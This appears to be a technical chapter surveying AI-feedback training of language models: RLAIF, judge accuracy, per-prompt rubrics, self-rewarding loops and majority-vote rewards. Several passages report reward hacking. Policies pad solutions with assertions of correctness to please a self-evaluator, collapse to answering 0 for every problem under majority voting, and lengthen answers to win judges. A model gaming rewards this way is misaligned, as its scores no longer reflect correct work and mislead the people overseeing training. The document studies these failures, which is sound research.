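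and it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, or $\Delta=\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. For $q=0.6$ that is a gap of 0.41. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so nothing in the label tells the reward model that the two answers were close.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge reasons before choosing, however, its explanation usually names a winner, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1 and makes the label nearly hard. They therefore forced these labels into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which caps the target gap at 0.41 however confident the judge is. Without the cap, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

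With detailed instructions and reasoning, the judge agreed with human choices on summaries 78.0 percent of the time, up from 76.1 percent with a bare prompt. Human annotators of the same dataset agree with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on easier pairs, where the human annotator had expressed high confidence. The best prompts reached 69.1 percent agreement on helpful dialogue and 72.1 percent on harmless dialogue. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent, and averaging over 16 sampled explanations also lowered it.

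The explanations contained factual errors of their own. In one, the judge marked a summary down for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, but the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

Small differences in agreement can matter after training. Annotators preferred the policy trained on labels with 78.0 percent agreement to the one trained on labels with 76.1 percent agreement in 59 percent of comparisons. Yet the reward model behind the preferred policy predicted human preferences on new pairs less accurately (74.2 percent against 77.9 percent), so a developer who chose the more accurate reward model would have ended up with the worse policy.

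### Scoring answers during training

A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. Direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected score under the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

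Suppose the judge gives probability 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 4. The expected score is 6.7, which becomes about 0.27 after linear rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. A small improvement in an answer can raise the expected score even when the most likely score stays the same. The drawback is that the judge has to score every answer the policy samples, so Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model as the judge.

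In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) replaced the ten-point scale with the log-probability that an evaluator answers "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. This was close to the accuracy of a run rewarded with the true answers, even though the model was its own evaluator.

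With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer on 1 percent of the prompts largely did, at least on problems with one numerical answer.

### Human judges compare the policies

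Lee and colleagues had three people rank the trained policies' answers in each case, with no ties allowed. The table gives win rates in percent. The corrected columns give the estimated win rate if both answers had the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected | Helpful dialogue | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| RLHF against SFT | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
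| RLAIF against RLHF | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| RLAIF with same-size judge against SFT | 68 | 59 | not run | not run |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74 | 65 | 66 | not given |
| Direct RLAIF against same-size RLAIF | 60 | 56 | not run | not run |

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful. They marked 64 percent of the SFT model's answers as harmless, 76 percent of the RLHF policy's and 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's.

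The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. Much of both policies' success on summaries came from length. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model, and correcting for length removes more than half of each policy's win-rate margin above 50%. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after this correction.

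Despite the tie, the two kinds of label may not have been equally good. Reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences on new pairs better than those trained on AI labels in all three tasks, by 5 points on summaries, 8 on helpful dialogue and 2 on harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to help choose the final version of each policy from four candidates, so AI feedback had a small influence on the RLHF policy too.

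More surprisingly, a judge the same size as the policy also improved it. The extra-small PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, but the policy trained on its labels won 68 percent of comparisons with the SFT model. This was not significantly different from the 71 percent achieved with the large judge (p = 0.07). Direct scoring by the extra-small model did better still. On helpful dialogue, the policy improved even though the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy.

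Combining human and AI labels on summaries did not help. A policy whose reward model was trained on both won 71 percent of comparisons with SFT, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations, such as training on AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones. They estimate that an AI label costs 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. Lambert reports that later studies had more success by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

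### Invented details in the summaries

Lee and colleagues compared the summaries side by side and noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes hallucinated where the RLAIF policy did not. In one case, a person with anxiety writes that their parents won't let them use the family's medical insurance. The RLHF summary adds "I'm 20 years old", which the post neither states nor implies. In another case, a woman is often described as "boring" in the RLHF summary but as "good" in the RLAIF summary. The RLAIF summaries had other faults, including run-on sentences and stock endings such as "How do I get over this?" that did not reflect the post.

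The team then had annotators who didn't know which policy had written which summary rank 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The differences were not statistically significant. A sample of 70 could easily miss a modest difference, so the test neither confirms the impression nor rules it out. The researchers had also picked the examples because they showed the pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, they present one of the RLAIF policy's summaries as a good one, although it gives the price of a used computer as 7,000kr. The writer of the original text had paid 5,000kr for the computer and about 2,000kr for a monitor from someone else.

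Summaries are also easy to judge because the prompt contains the post. The judge can detect an invented age by comparing the summary with the post, and its instructions named accuracy as a criterion. For a question such as when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Fewer hallucinations in summaries would therefore not imply fewer in answers from memory.

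### Imitating the judge instead

A developer with access to a stronger model can ask it to compare answers or to write them. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open projects did both, but used GPT-3.5 to write the answers for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. An improvement after training on the preference labels might therefore come from the stronger teacher rather than from learning by feedback.

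Sharma and colleagues compared two training pipelines on the same set of prompts. The standard pipeline trained a base model with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. The alternative used only SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval with the same model and judging prompt they had used to label the training pairs, which should favour the DPO-trained model.

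Adding feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than ten points for most base models, but not for Llama 7B. However, SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and supplied the labels, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

To explain this, Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's answers, preference training did worse than imitating the teacher, because the pairs contained too few good answers to reinforce. The exact solution to the training objective has the same limit, because feedback reweights the answers the policy already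 gives.

The toy problem does not fully match the experiment, because each pair in the experiment included an answer from the teacher. Another test suggests that the result depends on the base model. Mistral 7B won 71.1 percent of comparisons after training on pairs built from its own answers and 68.5 percent after training on pairs built from Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B won less than 48 percent with either set.

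Sharma and colleagues themselves point out that the objection does not apply to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so a model trained on their preferences can turn out quite different from one trained to imitate them.

It also does not apply where there is no stronger model to imitate. Constitutional AI did not use one, and neither did Lee and colleagues when they used the same checkpoint as judge and starting policy. It is more likely to apply to their main result on summaries. The SFT model had learned from human-written Reddit summaries, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those references 79 percent of the time. But no policy in the study was trained to imitate summaries by the judge, the large PaLM 2, and doing so might have worked just as well.

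A weak judge can also work if it is trained on human preferences. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of Anthropic's human preference data and used it to label the remaining pairs. Policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well or better when trained on these labels instead of the original human ones. For the smallest policy, the small model's labels also worked better than those from GPT-4 with a labelling prompt. Where the small model disagreed with the human label, it chose the better answer nearly half the time. Tao and Li measured quality with another reward model and with GPT-4, so these results do not show that people would agree.

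### Rubrics written for each prompt

Since 2025, developers have increasingly broken the judge's task into a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A smaller judge then checks each sampled answer, and GRPO trains the policy on the result. In the explicit version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

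$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those for avoiding common mistakes 0.9. A rubric for the Curie question might have four items: the answer gives 1911 (essential), names chemistry (important), mentions the earlier prize (optional) and does not confuse the two dates (a common mistake). An answer that meets every criterion except naming chemistry scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An answer that meets all four but adds an invented anecdote still scores 1, because no criterion covers the anecdote.

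In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7 |
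| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric, and the combination helped most. Feedback also beat imitation of the expert answers by a wide margin here. But HealthBench grades answers against rubrics much like the ones used in training, which favours the policies that learned from rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. A policy trained with science rubrics scored 7 percent higher on it, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's score alone.

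Whether a rubric rewards truth depends on the criteria its author chose. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure ancient artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria include listing exactly five artifacts, choosing each from a different culture and conveying a sense of mystery. None requires that the artifacts exist, and the only one that mentions accuracy also covers clarity and organization and is in the lower-priority group.

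Rubrics can also supplement programs that check answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-graded open questions has worked better than training on either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalize a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer, which checking only the answer would miss. The QuRL method draws its criteria from web pages, so some of the information comes from outside the judge.

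### What laboratories report

Anthropic still uses a constitution, but it has replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors. When Anthropic released the document, it wrote that Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. These rankings are a later form of the AI comparisons from 2022.

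People still provide some of the feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that crowdworkers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's description of the training process gives no breakdown of human and AI labels.

Lambert notes that NVIDIA has also trained several of its Nemotron models on a mix of human preferences, bought from the company Scale AI, and feedback from language models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult written safety policies. Lambert considers this closely related to Constitutional AI.

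Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. This fits AlpacaFarm's finding that a single GPT-4 prompt was far more consistent than crowdworkers but produced a weaker model. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human labels later. Many companies regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, which helps explain why they publish so little about how they combine the two.

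## Models that grade their own answers

In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a policy improved even though its judge was a fixed copy of its own starting checkpoint. In self-rewarding training, the current policy is also the judge, so every update changes both. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* because developers using ordinary RLHF freeze the reward model after fitting it to human preferences, which prevents it from improving along with the policy.

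### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. One set has 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers, and the other has 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Open Assistant includes people's rankings of several answers to each prompt but no written grades. The team therefore fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 answers, used it to write the grades, and kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. SFT of Llama 2 70B on both sets produced the model for iteration 1.

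A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. The current model samples four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times, and the average is the answer's score. If the four averages are 4.33, 4, 4 and 3.33, the answer with 4.33 becomes the chosen answer, the one with 3.33 becomes the rejected answer, and the other two go unused. A prompt whose answers all tie yields no pair. Training on the pairs with DPO produces the next model, which answers and grades in the following round. The first round of grading yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

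The model follows a scoring prompt that awards an answer up to five points for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organized, and showing expert knowledge without padding. None of the points explicitly requires the answer to be true. The prompt also calls for "web search knowledge", although the model had no access to search. An answer that dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1903 could get all five points unless the model detected the error and withheld the point for expertise.

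Agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the wording of this prompt. Before any training on grading examples, agreement was 65.1 percent with this prompt and 26.6 percent with one that described five quality levels as multiple-choice options. Despite its name, the loop also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, whose comparisons of checkpoints during training determined when each round should stop.

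### Results over three iterations

The table gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the average answer length in characters, the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did, and accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Iteration | Win rate (%) | Length | Judging accuracy (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT only) | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 35.5 |
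| 2 | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 31.9 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, they preferred the later models more often. Most of the judge's improvement came from the human rankings in the seed data, which raised its accuracy from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. Two rounds of self-rewarding added three more points.

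Mathematics and logical reasoning gained least. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues point to the seed prompts, few of which call for reasoning, and suggest that the method mainly helps models "better utilize their existing knowledge". Although GPT-4 preferred the model twice as often, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, which tests recall of short facts, fell by more than three points. The researchers had expected little change or some decline on such benchmarks because the training prompts did not resemble them.

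### Why grading can be easier than answering

A model can improve by grading its own answers only if the grades contain information the answers lack. Grading a proposed answer means choosing between two outputs, accept or reject, while writing one means finding the right token at every step. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether models find it easier to recognize facts than to produce them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers continued training them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly.

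Their tests of commercial models suggest how much a judge could add. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. If it checks one right and one wrong score separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70 percent of cases and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 percent. In the remaining cases it accepts or rejects both, which yields no preference pair. About 97 percent of the resulting pairs would therefore favour the right score, and training on them with DPO would make the model more likely to give that score at the first attempt.

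This calculation is optimistic because Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by altering the right ones. A model may be less likely to reject its own mistakes, since it assigned them enough probability to generate them. The researchers also did not train any model on its own verdicts.

### When the judge lacks the fact

The advantage disappears when the model has seen too little about a fact. Few web pages repeat winning lottery numbers, and the commercial models were poor at both producing and recognizing them, especially for older draws. A judge that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones produces pairs that carry no information about truth. Its grades then depend on the other qualities the scoring prompt rewards, such as coverage, organization and an expert tone, and training would teach the policy to write more detailed answers that are still wrong.

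A false belief does more damage than a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model has wrongly learned that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903, it will tend to write that date and to give answers containing it the higher grade. Training on each of these preference pairs then makes the error more likely. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, can add to the problem.

Out-of-date facts fall between these cases. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge that does this can't tell current answers from obsolete ones. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with weekly music charts. They were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

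Longer reasoning did not raise the commercial models' overall accuracy at checking these facts. A second model may not supply the missing fact either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 percent of the time on stock prices, but they failed on the same items more than twice as often as they would by chance.

### Why progress stalls

Even where the judge starts out useful, the preference pairs become less informative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds and had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, because the policy's worst answers improved along with its best. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

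$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(s(y_c)-s(y_r))\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

The last factor is the difference between the update that would make the chosen answer more probable and the one that would make the rejected answer more probable. For two near-paraphrases, these updates are almost the same, so the difference is small. Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Their results look more like a slowdown than the collapse of training they describe. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7 percent after SFT to 13.3, 17.0, 17.5 and 19.9 percent over the four rounds.

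The model's ability to grade also falls behind its ability to answer. DPO on pairs of answers trains the model to answer, and any improvement in grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured both abilities in a version of self-rewarding that started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.9 to 35.5 percent, while the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on a fixed set of answer pairs fell from 56.5 to 53.0 percent.

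With a weaker starting model, the judge may be useless from the beginning. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the judge in a self-rewarding Mistral 7B was right on about 50 percent of benchmark pairs, no better than chance. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate was still 10.7 percent. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B raised its raw win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, but its answers also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 percent.

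### Repairs to the judge and the pairs

Several groups have tried to keep models improving over repeated rounds of self-rewarding. The table compares the length-controlled win rate after the last round of plain self-rewarding with the rate after each group's fix. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the starting models and evaluation set-ups differ.

| Repair | Starting model | Plain (%) | Repaired (%) |
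|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the judge (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Consistency between two rewards (Zhou and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 24.9 |
| Pairs from past and future models (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 27.9 |

Meta-rewarding trains the judge directly. The model grades each answer 11 times, then compares pairs of its own written judgements to pick the more accurate one. DPO on the preferred and rejected judgements trains it to grade, alongside the usual training to answer. The gain of four points is modest, and the model soon came to favour high scores when comparing judgements. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones.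 The team trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds. By the end, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 percent of the 170 fixed pairs, compared with 53.0 percent under plain self-rewarding, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues use two rewards contained in a model trained with DPO, the verdict it writes as a judge and the score $s(y)$ from the DPO loss. In plain self-rewarding, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as expected if at least one of them were random. Their method adds a penalty for disagreement and trains only on pairs where both rewards prefer the same answer. It beat a run with an outside reward model, which reached 15.9 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test and on school mathematics barely changed, so the method improved how the model answered rather than what it knew. Requiring agreement also doesn't protect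 against false beliefs, because both rewards come from the same parameters and can favor the same wrong answer, such as 1903.

*CREAM* (2024) instead regularizes for consistency between the rewards of successive rounds. The method outperformed plain self-rewarding in every round, and also outperformed self-rewarding with a KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues keep the two answers in a pair from growing alike by taking them from different stages of training. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one from either the current policy or the original SFT model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model's best answer outscores the current policy's best, that answer becomes the chosen one in a second set of pairs, on which the current policy then trains. Most of the benefit comes from using the original SFT model's answers, which reached 25.7 percent without the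 future model. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 50.5 to 54.4 percent, compared with 51.9 percent at best for plain self-rewarding. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, at 38.7 against 35.6 percent.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with a separate judging model, Auto-J. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. When a better judge is available, there seems to be little reason for the policy to grade itself.

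### A verifier that learns from reference solutions

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a separate verifier to find errors. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it when the prompt includes a correct solution. They show one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and have it criticize an attempt. The verifier is a second copy that learns to match the first copy's output probabilities without seeing the reference, so it doesn't need one after training. It also earns a reward for a correct verdict.

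They tested it in repeated rounds of criticism and revision on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. On hard mathematics, revision with the trained verifier produced up to twice as many correct final answers as revision with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5 percent without a verifier, 2.1 percent with an untrained one and 21.0 percent with the trained one. Untrained verifiers gave higher scores in each round even though accuracy stayed flat.

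Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this loop, starting from a model that further reinforcement learning no longer improved. Its first attempts, made without any verifier, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent correct on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the hardest. This is the clearest evidence here that learning to use criticism can also improve first attempts. Across both sets of problems, first attempts improved from 23.7 to 29.8 percent when the generator criticized its own work and to 31.2 percent with the trained verifier, so much of the gain did not require that verifier.

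In all these runs, however, the reward came from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. The criticism helped the generator reach that answer but did not determine what counted as correct. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) ask whether a self-trained verifier escapes the circularity of self-grading or only moves it elsewhere. Here, the method avoids circularity by using reference solutions and known answers, so it still depends on outside information about what is correct. A verifier can apply what it learns about faulty algebra to new problems, but learning that Curie's second prize came in 1911 would not help it check the date of anyone else's.

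### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the first theoretical guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. Their model of the process replaces the written grade with the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective, with the current policy as the reference model, gives

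$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales, so the most likely answer gains at the expense of the rest. In the earlier example, the policy answers 1903 half the time and 1911 and 1921 a quarter of the time each. With β = 0.5, each round cubes these probabilities before rescaling. The probability of 1903 rises to 80 percent after one round and 99.6 percent after two.

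The theorem covers learning from a finite sample of $n$ pairs per round. It assumes that the class of models in training contains the exact solution, and that β is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It also needs two positive constants. The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its own most likely answer, over all prompts and rounds. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the most likely answer after $T$ rounds, and let $\kappa_0$ be the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's top probability. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

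$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right]$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is still not confident in its most likely answer. It shrinks as $n$ grows, and the influence of a poor starting model, measured by $\kappa_0$, decreases exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the process works for models for which a single round would fail.

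Under their definitions, further rounds can help less than it appears from the formula. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, no prompt can contribute more than $1/c$ to the average $\kappa_0$. The second term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first even when $T=1$, so for a given $c$, further rounds can at most halve the bound.

The bound is also of little use for long answers. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least seven million. With the roughly 4,000 pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first round of grading, $\sqrt{n}$ is only 63, so the bound is far above one and rules nothing out. It can be informative for answers of a few tokens, such as a year.

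The experiments also do not follow the theory closely. Fu and colleagues predict fast early gains and then a plateau, and cite Yuan and colleagues' results as an example, but the win rate in those results rose by 5.4 points and then by 5.1. The length-controlled win rate of Zhou and colleagues' plain Mistral 7B rose for one round and then fell, which the theory does not predict. Every extra token lowers a text's log-probability, so a reward based on log-probability would favour short answers, whereas written grades made answers longer. The theory does not address this difference because it assumes that all answers have the same length.

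The theorem concerns the model's confidence in its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". A policy that ends up giving 1903 with 99.6 percent probability satisfies the guarantee as well as one that gives 1911. If the most likely answer is usually right, raising its probability improves accuracy, as rewarding agreement among a model's samples also can. But a log-probability reward always ranks answers in the same order as the policy does. A written grade can mark down the policy's most likely answer, which is how self-grading could correct an error, but the theory doesn't cover this case.

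## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Instead of asking a model for its confidence or a grade, a developer can sample its answer several times and count how often the samples agree. Majority-vote training uses this agreement as the reward. The policy writes $n$ solutions to a problem, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer $\hat a$ becomes the label. A solution $y$ then earns

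$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its final answer is } \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy, which then generates and labels the next batch of solutions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note that this takes no more computation than training on true answers, because these algorithms already sample many solutions to each problem. The hope is that correct reasoning will lead to the same answer, while mistakes will lead to different ones. On mathematics problems, the majority answer is right more often than a single sample.

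### The same rule in two cases

Suppose a model gives the true answer in 50 percent of its samples and no other answer as often. With enough samples, the true answer wins the vote. By the exact solution of the training objective, the winner's share of the probability then moves from $p$ to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.5, the share of the true answer goes from 50 to 88, 98 and 99.8 percent over three rounds.

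Now suppose the model gives one false answer 50 percent of the time, the true answer 30 percent and various others 20 percent. Training rewards the false answer because it is the most common, and its share follows the same path towards 100 percent. Accuracy falls from 30 percent to 7.2, then 1.1, then 0.15 percent.

He and colleagues formalize this by proving that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, the policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. Real training takes one gradient step per round, so the policy changes more slowly than in the formula. A vote over few samples can also miss the policy's most common answer. In the second case, the true answer gets more votes than the false one about 20 percent of the time with 8 samples and about 8 percent with 32. These votes slow the true answer's decline, but the false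 answer still wins more often.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods read the model's confidence from its token probabilities. One reward is the negative of the average entropy, where the entropy of the next-token distribution is $H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$ over all tokens $v$. An even split between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the reward favours text in which the model rarely hesitates. Self-certainty instead measures how far each next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$:

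$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

A developer can also reward the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, or the probability of the solution as a whole, which is the product of its token probabilities.

The choice between rewarding the product of token probabilities and rewarding their average log-probability affects how training goes wrong more than what the reward encourages at first. If a solution has 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the product is 0.35. Adding 90 repetitive tokens with probability 0.99 lowers the product to 0.14 but raises the average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.020. A policy can therefore increase the product by writing less, or increase the average by padding.

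When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, the probability reward produced very short answers. The two entropy-based rewards, one of which was the average log-probability, produced repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so a policy cannot increase its reward just by changing the length or wording of the text before it.

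### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining. The three training sets were DAPO, 12,000 problems from MATH, and 919 older problems from AIME, an American school competition. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The team measured accuracy on problems from other competitions and, for comparison, ran the same training with true answers.

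At its best, majority voting roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. On MATH and AIME, it matched training on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest of the three, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75 percent of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same moment. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

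The collapse follows from the objective, because a policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets perfect agreement, and learning to do that can be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it answered 0 to every problem, and because all its samples agreed, each earned the full reward. Yet it could still solve some of the problems. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel under friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0.

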